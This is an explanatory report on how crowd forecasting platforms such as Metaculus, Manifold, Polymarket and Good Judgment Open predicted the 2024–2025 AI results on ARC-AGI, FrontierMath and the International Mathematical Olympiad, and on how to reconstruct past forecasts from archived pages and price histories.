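# How crowd platforms forecast the reasoning-model milestones of 2024 and 2025

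## The three milestones, the forecasting platforms and the earlier record

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and within ten months models of this kind had reached three milestones that AI researchers were watching closely. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a version of its next model, o3, that scored above 85% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 19 July 2025, the company announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

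People had been forecasting these events in public, some of them for years, on websites where anyone can bet on a future event or submit a probability for it. The main sources here are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Good Judgment Open, along with a few surveys. Comparing their forecasts with the results is difficult because "AI beats ARC" and "AI wins gold" can each mean several things. In 2022 a set of paid forecasts of AI test scores turned out far too low on mathematics, so the question about 2024 and 2025 is whether the crowds underpredicted progress again.

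### What the three tests measure

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, every red cell gains yellow neighbours on its diagonals, and every blue cell gains orange neighbours above, below and to the sides (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, 2026). A person needs about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Because every puzzle has its own rule, remembering other puzzles helps little, and for years language models did badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Systems built specially for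 the puzzles did much better, and the best had reached 55.5% on the private set by the end of the 2024 competition.

The original version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles, 400 harder public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones. The semi-private set is for models that run on their makers' servers, since testing them means sending the puzzles over the internet. The private set stays on the competition's own offline machines. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, reserves its grand prize for an open-source system that scores at least 85% on the private set under a compute limit, and nobody won it in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI's December result (75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit, 87.5% with 172 times the computing power) came from the semi-private set, so it could not have won the prize at any score. OpenAI confirmed that the o3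 it released on 16 April 2025 was a different version from the one tested in December, which has become known as "o3 preview".

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

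FrontierMath is closer to research mathematics. The research group Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The model submits a short program that returns a number or a formula, and it earns one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

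One of the samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* starts from a sequence of integers in which each term depends on the previous four, with coefficients of up to twelve digits. The task is to find the smallest prime *p* that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers (a number system in which two numbers are close if a high power of *p* divides their difference). In the published solution, *p* has to divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621, whose only common prime factor, 9811, is the answer. Marking takes no judgement, so a model that guessed the shortcut but could not show why it works would earn the same point as one that could.

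FrontierMath's answer key was also often wrong. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from 2024 and 2025 are not exactly comparable with current ones. The score OpenAI announced for o3, which *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives as 25%, is from the older version. As of late 2026, little of the test remains unsolved. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

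The olympiad is the only one of the three milestones designed for people. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days, with three problems a day, and human graders mark the proof for each problem from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. In the first problem of 2025, *n* different lines must together cover every point (*a*, *b*) with positive whole-number coordinates and *a* + *b* no greater than *n* + 1, where *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every *n*, but a contestant who wrote only that would get at most one point out of seven under the marking practice that Epoch AI (2025) described shortly before the contest.

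Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold medals, so the cutoff score varies with the difficulty of the paper. Whether an AI's score would earn gold therefore depends partly on how the human contestants did that year. Epoch AI found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, while the other seven required five. In 2026 the cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one member of the UK team won gold with four complete solutions and one extra point.

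Google DeepMind had come close in July 2024, when its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the computation took up to three days. The 2025 results came from reasoning models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced OpenAI's announcement of 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, without tools or internet access, for 35 points. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced the same score for Google on 21 July, but the olympiad's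 own coordinators marked Google's proofs.

Willison (2025), in a post under the same title, collected two explanations for the two-day gap. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had respected a request from the olympiad's board to wait until independent experts had verified the results. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. The marking matters more to a forecaster than this disagreement, because a contract could require an official result. The top score was also beaten in July 2026, when Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks for their models on that month's problems, as AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported.

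### How each platform arrives at a number

On Manifold and Polymarket, the forecast is a price. Traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 0.10 on a share that costs 0.30, so they buy, which pushes the price up. People who think 0.30 is too high sell, which pushes it down. Readers treat the resulting price as the crowd's probability.

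Manifold traders stake mana, a play currency that nobody can cash out. They can always trade against a formula, so one enthusiast with enough mana can move a quiet market alone. Polymarket traders stake real money and trade with each other. Real money gives them more reason to be careful, but it can also distort prices. A trader who is certain that a share at 0.95 will pay out in ten months earns little more than 5% for the wait and may prefer to put the money elsewhere. A price of 95% may therefore understate the traders' confidence.

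Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a median, called the community prediction, that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 50%, in that order. The plain median is 15%. With invented weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from oldest to newest, the halfway point of the total weight falls on the fourth forecast, so the published number is 40%. The weighting keeps forecasts that are never updated from holding the number down after news. Many Metaculus questions ask for a date or a score instead of a yes or no. For these, each forecaster submits a whole distribution, and the headline figure is the median of the combined distribution.

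Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, also collects probabilities directly, but its consensus is the median of only the most recent 40% of current forecasts. For the same five people, those are the last two forecasts, 40% and 50%, so the consensus is 45%. The same opinions can therefore produce 15%, 40% or 45% depending on how a platform combines them, and a gap between two platforms doesn't necessarily mean that their users disagreed.

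Survey respondents, by contrast, answer once and rarely revise. The largest survey in this report, run by the group AI Digest, drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Every question was optional, so the number of respondents varies by question. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the survey period, so answers from before and after the announcement can be compared.

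### The Hypermind forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays its users for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most relevant here are MATH, which has contest problems with short answers, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two measured how well models recognise images altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10) and actions in video (Something Something v2). A year later Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results.

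| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MATH forecast is the best-known miss. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt considered bold at the time. The top score came within two points of that figure three years early. Both the MATH and the MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which should happen to each forecast about one time in ten. The forecasters underestimated progress on these two benchmarks but overestimated it on robustness.

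Timing explains part of the miss. Google published Minerva, the model behind the 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been near 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. The 21% forecast for 2023 would have been wrong anyway. Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters were careless or badly equipped, since the prize money came to about $80 per person per test and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 using software without that limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, which poor incentives and clumsy software can't explain.

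The next round of forecasts was more accurate on at least some platforms. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and recorded the Metaculus forecasts from the same date. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd was a little more optimistic than he was and did slightly better. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's users forecast, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low, even though they had an extra month of information. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, since he estimated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first and Hypermind last, with the participants of a 2022 tournament on existential risk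 in between.

In the earlier record, everyone whose forecasts Steinhardt checked did badly in the first year, and the Metaculus crowd did well in the second. One difference between the two rounds is how high scores already were when people made their forecasts. In 2021, MATH scores were very low and few teams had seriously tried the benchmark. By July 2022, the score had reached 50%, and forecasters could take that large jump into account. Two rounds are too few to establish a rule, but if forecasts tend to be worse when scores start very low, FrontierMath was the most likely place for that to happen again. The best models before o3 solved only about 2% of it, whereas anyone forecasting the 2025 olympiad already knew about Google's silver-medal result.

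## How to recover what a platform forecast on a given date

The page of a finished question usually shows a price near 0 or 100%, which reveals little about what people expected beforehand. To judge the forecasters, a reader needs the last number recorded before the result became public (the eve-of-result forecast) and the rules that applied that day. A reader can recover both by choosing a cutoff date, finding the price history or a dated copy of the page, recording the number of forecasters and the trading volume, and reading the rules as they stood then.

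### Cutoffs and price histories

A cutoff just before an official announcement can be too late, because the price may already reflect part of the news. Notes on the price chart of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* link a 20-point rise to an online article, later retracted, about Google DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal result. The company's own announcement then added another 30 points.

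The hour matters too, because OpenAI announced its olympiad result on 19 July 2025 and a price dated "19 July" could come from before or after the announcement. The organisers had scheduled the contest for 10 to 20 July, and a cutoff before it began would also exclude anything traders learned from seeing the problems.

Manifold and Polymarket both publish detailed price histories. Manifold's *API* documentation describes a public list of bets, with the time of each bet and the price before and after it. To find the price at 00:00 UTC on 19 July 2025, a program can request the latest bet before 1752883200000 (that time in milliseconds since the start of 1970) and read the price after that bet. The open-source library manifoldpy has a function for the price at any chosen time. Its function for the final price is unsuitable here because that price includes the reaction to the result. In late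 2024 Manifold also offered all its trades as a bulk download, but it had last updated the files on 6 July 2024, five months before o3.

Polymarket's *Get prices history* describes a public service that returns prices between any two times, down to the minute. The service does not return volume or trader counts.

Metaculus shows each question's history as a graph, but the same forecasts can produce different histories depending on how they are combined. The data guide on skills.sh lists a recency-weighted method, which is the default, and an unweighted one. Only the recency-weighted method matches the community prediction that visitors saw. Until November 2024, the site also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records. Metaculus' *FAQ* reports that this and the community prediction were almost equally accurate on questions that resolved in 2021,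 but the two shouldn't be mixed in one series.

A list of bets doesn't include a question's earlier wording, so recovering it requires a copy of the page from that time. Many Manifold pages survive at the addresses where the company deployed successive versions of its site. The archive date of such a copy can be badly wrong.

### Dating a copy from its contents

In Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, traders bet on whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems within the contestants' time limits. A result counted only if reliable publications reported it by 20 August 2025. Five copies of the page each show a different price.

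| Price | Traders | Volume in mana | Storage date | Clue on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 36 | 8,832 | September 2024 | Closing date appears only as "2025" |
| 77% | 52 | 37,000 | January 2025 | Closing date appears as 20 August |
| 69% | 142 | 110,000 | November 2025 | A comment mentions a test on 2 April |
| 52% | 216 | 150,000 | September 2025 | Latest comments match a copy from 24 May |
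| 44% | 294 | 250,000 | July 2025 | A comment cites a paper from June 2025 |

Sorting the prices by storage date can't give the right order, because trading was due to end on 20 August, yet the copies with storage dates in September and November both show an open market. In that order, the prices would run 65%, 77%, 44%, 52% and 69%, wrongly suggesting that traders lost confidence before the olympiad and slowly regained it afterwards.

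The trader count gives the true order because it includes everyone who has ever bet on the market, so it never falls. The volume rises in the same order. The prices were therefore, in order, 65%, 77%, 69%, 52% and 44%.

The comments on Manifold's copies help to date them. On the 69% copy, traders argue about a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 on 2 April, so the copy is from April at the earliest. The 52% copy has the same latest comments as the copy from 24 May, which suggests a date around late May. It lacks the later comments on the 44% copy, one of which cites a paper from June, so the 44% copy's July storage date is plausible. The closing date helps with the two oldest copies. When a market closes in a later year, the site seems to print only the year. That would place the 65% copy in 2024 and the 77% copy in 2025, which matches their storage dates.

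The list of bets could date the copies more precisely. Each bet includes the trader's identifier, so a program can count distinct traders from the market's first day. The 44% copy should date from between the first bets of the 294th and 295th traders.

With the copies in date order, the price peaks around January and then falls, while traders discuss how badly leading models write proofs. The copy showing 44% is the closest in date to the result, but it could have been saved weeks before 18 July. All five copies show the same rules, so their prices refer to the same event.

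### From a date forecast to a probability

Forecasters on Metaculus question 6728, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, predicted a date instead of answering yes or no. In October 2024, the combined distribution of its 281 forecasters put a 25% chance on a date before March 2025, 50% before July 2026 and 75% before October 2028.

To compare this with a yes-or-no market on the 2025 olympiad, one needs the probability of a gold by July 2025. That month is 4 months into the 16-month gap between the first two dates, and the gap holds 25 percentage points of probability. If those points are spread evenly over the gap, the answer is

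25% + 25% × 4/16 = 31.25%,

or roughly 30%. Without the assumption of an even spread, the quartiles show only that the probability was between 25% and 50%.

The assumption is doubtful because the olympiad happens once a year. A careful forecast would rise steeply each July and hardly at all in between, which would put the probability by the end of July 2025 above 31%. Metaculus users can't easily draw such steps, since the site has them build a forecast from at most five smooth curves.

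Old forecasts have the opposite effect. No olympiad took place between October 2024 and March 2025, so the 25% probability before March can hardly reflect forecasts of a win in those months. Some of it may come from people who had expected a gold in 2023 or 2024 and never updated. Metaculus now automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user changes the setting. But this question opened in March 2021 and closes in January 2100, so 10% is almost eight years.

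Suppose 10 of the 25 points lay on dates that had already passed by October 2024. Removing them lowers the probability by July 2025 to (31.25 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 24%. The true size of this correction is unknown, so "roughly 30%" is as precise as the conversion should be.

The full distribution requires no interpolation, because its cumulative curve gives the probability of resolution before any date. Many copies preserve less than the October one. A March 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) shows only years, with a median of 2026 and quartiles of 2025 and 2028. The same interpolation gives anything from under 25% to nearly 40% for July 2025, depending on where in those years the dates fell.

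Even an exact figure would be a forecast of a different event from the one that happened in July 2025, because the question required an open-source model. An open-source gold would also count as a gold for AI in general, but an AI could win gold without being open-source, and the leading companies usually keep their best models closed. So the 31% is at most a lower limit on the probability the same people would have given to any AI winning gold. Manifold's 65% from September 2024 had no open-source condition, so the gap between the two numbers needn't mean the two crowds disagreed about AI progress.

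OpenAI and Google won their golds with closed models, and the Metaculus question was still open in a copy from about October 2025, with an estimate of 15 August 2026. Scoring the 31% against the July results would wrongly count it as an underprediction, because the event in the question hadn't happened.

Manifold's traders ran into the same problem. One commenter on the 2025 market noticed that "money markets" stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%, and another guessed that the money markets required an open-source AI. The rules of a real-money olympiad market on Struct, a site that displays trading data, support the guess. Under those rules, the market resolves Yes if "any AI" gets a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the sources that decide it are the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their system before the first day of the olympiad,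 which a reader could not have learned from the market's title alone.

### Thin questions, edited titles and duplicate markets

The number of participants indicates how reliable a price is. In an example in Manifold's documentation, one bet of 10 mana moved a price from 53.0% to 57.3%. The 2025 olympiad market had only 36 traders when its price was 65%, so a difference of a few points from another market at that time means little.

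Even in a large market, one trader can keep the price from falling. On Chen's market, a trader placed a standing order to buy 10,000 mana of Yes shares at 70%. While such an order is in place, the price can't fall below 70% unless other traders sell enough shares to fill it, so a flat price may reflect one person's view.

On Metaculus, the total number of forecasters can overstate how many are still paying attention. The site weights recent forecasts so that roughly the square root of the total must update before the community prediction moves substantially. For 281 forecasters, that is about 17. Question 6728 gained only 15 new forecasters between October 2024 and about October 2025, though earlier ones may also have updated.

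Titles change as well. The web address of question 6728 lacks the words "open-source", which suggests that someone added them to the title later. Metaculus discourages changes once forecasting has begun and typically notes them in the question and its comments, so a reader can check there. The new title only made the question clearer if the rules had always contained the open-source condition; otherwise, the earliest forecasts were about a different event. The October 2024 forecast is unaffected because the title already had the words by then.

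Chen's market records that its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024. A trader who had read the old title as "before 2025 begins" then had reason to change their bet, even without any news about AI.

Comments can change the meaning of a market even when the title stays the same. In January 2025, with the price at about 82%, traders on Chen's market disagreed about whether a gold-level score on the 2024 problems would count. The market would resolve Yes if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who had publicly disagreed about the question, acknowledged a success. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. The 82% therefore came partly from traders who thought the 2024 problems would count, which would have made a Yes easier to reach.

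Several copies of Chen's market can cause a more serious error. Manifold's page shows 0 traders, the heading "Resolved N/A" and the date 9 December. Manifold labels cancelled markets N/A, so anyone who trusted the heading would drop the site's big olympiad market from the record.

The heading belongs to the cash version of the market. For a time, Manifold ran two versions of some markets, one in mana and one in a "sweepstakes" currency that users could exchange for money. A user who asked in the comments why the sweepstakes version had closed was told that its resolution criteria weren't good enough for such a market and that Manifold had created it "in haste".

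The copies headed N/A show a cancelled cash version of the market. The play-money version stayed open, and its prices belong in the record. On a second Manifold copy with the N/A heading, the comments from January 2025 include a purchase of 5,000 mana that moved the price from 81% to 82%. A third copy has the same heading and, further down, a preview of the market at 82%. A copy of the play-money page from about 12 July 2025 shows the market still open at 45%, with about 2,900 traders and a volume of 5 million mana.

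According to the documentation, each market has one field that contains "MANA" or "CASH" and another that contains the identifier of its twin, so readers can check such cases directly.

In March 2025 Manifold told its investors that it had shut down the sweepstakes, the cash versions of its markets, partly because fewer people than expected had used them. Old deployments of the site still showed traces of them. The 69% copy of the other olympiad market, for example, still offers newcomers sweepstakes currency, although its newest comments are from April or later. An old page layout can therefore appear with newer prices, so neither the layout nor the storage date reliably shows a copy's age.

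## ARC-AGI: what was forecast before o3, and how the questions ended

On 18 December 2024, two days before OpenAI announced o3, every known score on the held-back ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was below 56%. The public leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles and accepts commercial models. Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, led it with 53.6%, and a team from MIT and Cornell had just scored 47.5%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A team called the ARChitects won the official contest, which used the private puzzles, with 53.5%, according to ARC Prize's list of winners.

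Berman's result hinted at what was coming, because he nearly quadrupled a language model's score by spending more computation on each puzzle. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 14% of the puzzles unaided. For each puzzle, Berman's system had the model write many short Python programs, ran them on the example pairs and based new versions on the most successful ones, up to 500 programs in all.

Two days later, ARC Prize reported that o3 preview had scored 75.7% on the same semi-private puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the same two settings gave 82.8% and 91.5%. An AI had therefore passed 85%, but only by exceeding the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and the grand prize was still unclaimed. Several questions with very similar titles ended differently for this reason.

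### Who would win the 2024 contest

In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), 45 people forecast the winning score in that year's contest. The question opened in June, when the best systems scored 34%. When it closed on 11 November, forecasters collectively put a 94% probability on a score of at least 55% but less than 70%, and 2% on the range from 40% to 55%, which contained the winning score of 53.5%.

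These forecasters, whom the site rates as more accurate than its average user, may well have missed so badly because they knew the standings but overlooked a rule. The best private-set score at the end of the contest was 55.5%, just inside the band they favoured. It does not appear on ARC Prize's list of winners, which contains only open-source solutions. Anyone who assumed that the highest score would win had good reason to be almost certain. The miss should not be read as overconfidence about AI, since the error in the score was about a point and a half.

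The same consensus gave a 1% chance that the winning score would be 85% or higher. That forecast was sound for the contest, but it did not indicate what a company could do outside the contest six weeks later.

In Metaculus' *Will conventional pre-LLM GOFAI* (2024), eight forecasters gave a 58% chance that the top system would include "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), meaning older techniques such as tree search or symbolic logic. The question resolved No. The winning team, the ARChitects, relied on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

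### An even chance of the grand prize

Manifold's traders were more hopeful about 2025. To resolve Yes, the market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of at least 85% on the private set, and its creator promised to keep that threshold even if Chollet changed the prize. A copy of the page from about mid-December 2024 shows a price of 49%, with 202 traders and a volume of 370,000 mana. None of its comments mention o3, so the price probably predates the o3 announcement.

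The market would resolve Yes only if the best open-source entry gained more than 30 points in a year within the contest's compute limit. Traders had some evidence that this was possible. One linked to the MIT team's paper on test-time training, which reported 61.9% on public puzzles for a combination of methods, and then bought Yes shares. Another pointed out that the prize excluded closed models, but added that a team could train an open model on a closed one's outputs. One optimist, explaining their confidence when the best score was about 30%, called it mostly "vibes" and mentioned the money going into AI and the status attached to beating the benchmark.

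According to ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 scores, a large ensemble of contest entries, each cheap to run, could score 81% on the private set. No single entry came close to that score, but the open-source teams already had most of the necessary ideas between them, which makes the 49% forecast look less reckless.

The market's 2024 counterpart was priced much lower, at 4%, in a list of related markets on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* Nobody won the prize that year. The copy of the page was saved in February 2025, but it still shows a live price for the 2024 market, so the numbers seem to be from 2024.

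The same copy shows how noisy these prices were. The 22 traders in the main market put 7% on a win before 2025 and 51% on a win in 2025 or 2026, for a total of 58% before 2027. Two markets listed beside it had the same deadline, but the one on a win "before 2027" stood at 78% and the one on a win "by end of 2026" at 68%. Because the three prices span 20 points, the 49% for 2025 is best read as "about even".

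In March 2025 ARC Prize launched the harder ARC-AGI-2 and moved the contest to it. The creator of the 49% market had fixed its criteria in advance, and its title later included the words "v1, 2024 dataset". Another market, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?*, switched to the new version with the prize. Its rules now required the winner to score 85% on ARC-AGI-2, which one trader called "crap". The two markets' prices had been close while both covered the same puzzles.

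| Approximate date of prices | 85% on the original private set by end of 2025 | Grand prize before January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before o3 | 57% | 53% |
| March 2025 | 29% | 12% |
| October and November 2025 | 12% | 9% |

The harder test explains the gap in Manifold's March prices. The fall in the middle column is more surprising, because o3 had just solved puzzles of this kind. But o3 was closed and expensive, and teams had little reason to keep working on the old private set once the contest no longer used it. Another copy of the list on Manifold shows the original-puzzle market at 7%. The grand prize was still unclaimed at the end of 2025.

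Someone who bought Yes at 49% because they expected AI to master these puzzles soon turned out within days to be right about AI, but still held a losing bet. The forecast was too high for the event defined in the market's rules, so it can't count as an underprediction.

### 85% by any model

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, created a Manifold market without the open-source condition, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. Traders could bet on several deadlines, the first of them 1 January 2025. The rules allowed commercial models, set a cost limit of roughly $10,000 and excluded methods that did suspiciously worse on the semi-private puzzles. Greenblatt acknowledged in the rules that it was unclear how the limit would apply to a private model with no published price, and o3 preview was such a model.

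The 91.5% run was far too expensive on any estimate. ARC Prize now puts its cost at $760,000, or 76 times the limit. The cheaper run probably met the cost limit but narrowly missed the required score. It scored 82.8%, or about 331 of the 400 puzzles, nine short of the 340 needed for 85%. Its cost is less certain because ARC Prize has revised its prices twice. The current table lists the run at $66,772 for 111 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), or about $600 per million. The other rows use a newer price of $80 per million, at which the same run would cost $8,880.

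The answer for 2024 therefore resolved No, even though an AI had publicly scored above 85% on the puzzles named in the question twelve days before the deadline. One trader sold 477 mana of Yes shares after the announcement and regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print". About three months later, another trader was still asking Greenblatt whether the answer should be No.

Both stored copies of this market are from after o3, so its forecast from just before the result would have to come from Manifold's list of bets. The forecasts for later deadlines show that traders took the cost limit seriously. In a copy from about mid-2025, they put 91% on success by 1 January 2026. By late October, the probability on Manifold had fallen to 82%, after only one more person had joined the market.

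The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on 24 July 2024 and attracted four forecasters. Their combined median was 8 July 2026, with the middle half of the distribution between June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved to 20 December 2024, more than eighteen months before the median and six months before the lower quartile. This is the clearest underprediction in the ARC record, but four forecasters are too few to represent a crowd.

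Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), which opened on 1 October 2024, has almost the same title, but the o3 announcement did not settle it. By about October 2025 it had 18 forecasters and a median forecast of 11 April 2026, according to a list beside an older Metaculus question, *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test* by isinlor (2020). A later copy shows 19 forecasters and a median of 18 June 2026.

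The questions must have ended differently because their criteria differed. Only the expensive runs of o3 preview passed 85%, and none of the runs used the private set. A question that resolved to 20 December must therefore have allowed a closed model, high costs and puzzles outside the private set. The question that stayed open must have ruled out at least one of these, and either a cost limit or a private-set requirement would have been enough. A delay in resolving it can't easily explain why forecasters in October 2025 still expected the event the following spring.

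Joining the two into one series would make it look as if the crowd expected 2026, saw the result in 2024 and then went back to expecting 2026.

Even traders who read a market's rules could be misinformed about o3. After o3 was announced, a Manifold user created a market on whether a model would match o3 preview's scores on ARC, FrontierMath and competitive programming using at most a million reasoning tokens per question. The market description put o3's usage at 5.7 billion tokens per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, that was the total for all 100 puzzles, so o3 used 57 million tokens per puzzle, or about 56,000 per attempt. The creator later realised that the high token count came from repeated attempts, considered cancelling the market and then resolved it Yes.

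### ARC-AGI-2 and the bet on Grok 4

When ARC Prize published the o3 scores, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3% on that test. Scores on the new test were close to zero, so forecasters were in a similar position to 2021.

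The main contest market that year was Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, which stood at 17% with 55 traders in a copy from July 2025. Its rules referred to the winner of the contest's Top Score Prize, although the title suggests that any system's score would count. The winning system had to be open-source and run offline on about $50 of compute per submission, or roughly $0.42 per puzzle. Traders worked this out in the comments. One had already bet No assuming more lenient rules and was pleased to find that the real conditions were stricter.

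Another trader made the opposite mistake and described it publicly just after the olympiad results of July 2025. The trader believed that markets underrate models on any benchmark where they already score above 10%, because people judge the remaining progress by how hard it would be for a human. On this view, a model that can solve some of the problems will soon solve most of them. ARC-AGI-2 seemed the obvious place to profit from this, so the trader bought in. But the price didn't move when xAI released Grok 4, a commercial model with a strong score on the test. The trader became suspicious and checked the rules, which excluded Grok 4 and any closed model that beat it. The trader sold and called the episode "kind of embarrassing".

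The flat price was correct because Grok 4 had almost no bearing on the event defined in the market's rules. Someone studying price reactions could easily conclude that the crowd had missed an important result.

The trader had looked for a market on the best score by any model and found none. Manifold had run a similar market in the spring, *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*. Its creator said that ARC-AGI-2 would count as a success if no AI system, with any amount of compute, reached 30% within three months of the benchmark's launch. That period ended before Grok 4 came out.

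By the end of the year, the results supported the trader's theory, and the bet would have lost. The contest winner, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly checked and improved its answers. It scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

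The Manifold market, by then more clearly titled *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, resolved No on 5 December 2025. Some commenters were still confused after the title changed. One asked what commercial models had to do with the market, and another wondered whether it might reopen for GPT-5.2.

### Forecasts of the 2025 winning score

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* split the same outcome into bands of ten points, which gives a better idea of the score traders expected than a 17% chance of reaching 50%. In an undated copy of the market, which had 29 traders, the expected score was 41.5%. Traders put a 23% chance on the band from 20% to 30%, where the result fell, and 33% on the band from 30% to 40%. The bands above 50% added up to about 25%, while the yes-or-no market stood at 16% on the same page. Anyone who noticed the gap could have bet against the high bands and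 bought Yes in the yes-or-no market, but such gaps can last when there are so few traders.

Forecasters on the other two platforms were closer. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), 17 people gave the correct band 54% and the 30% to 45% band 28%. The rules now specified that a disqualified model's score would not count, which removed much of the previous year's ambiguity. These forecasters also had an easier task than Manifold's traders had in the summer, because their final consensus dates from the contest's last day, when the standings were public.

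In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people forecast what the top score in those standings would be on 31 August. Their median was 23.95%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 22% to 26.7%. The median was close to the winner's 24.03%, but this was partly luck. Under ARC Prize's rules, the standings during the contest were based on the semi-private puzzles, while the final ranking used the private ones. The forecasts were also for a date two months before the contest ended. The group was the largest to forecast any ARC score that year, and it did not expect the contest to produce a leap like o3's.

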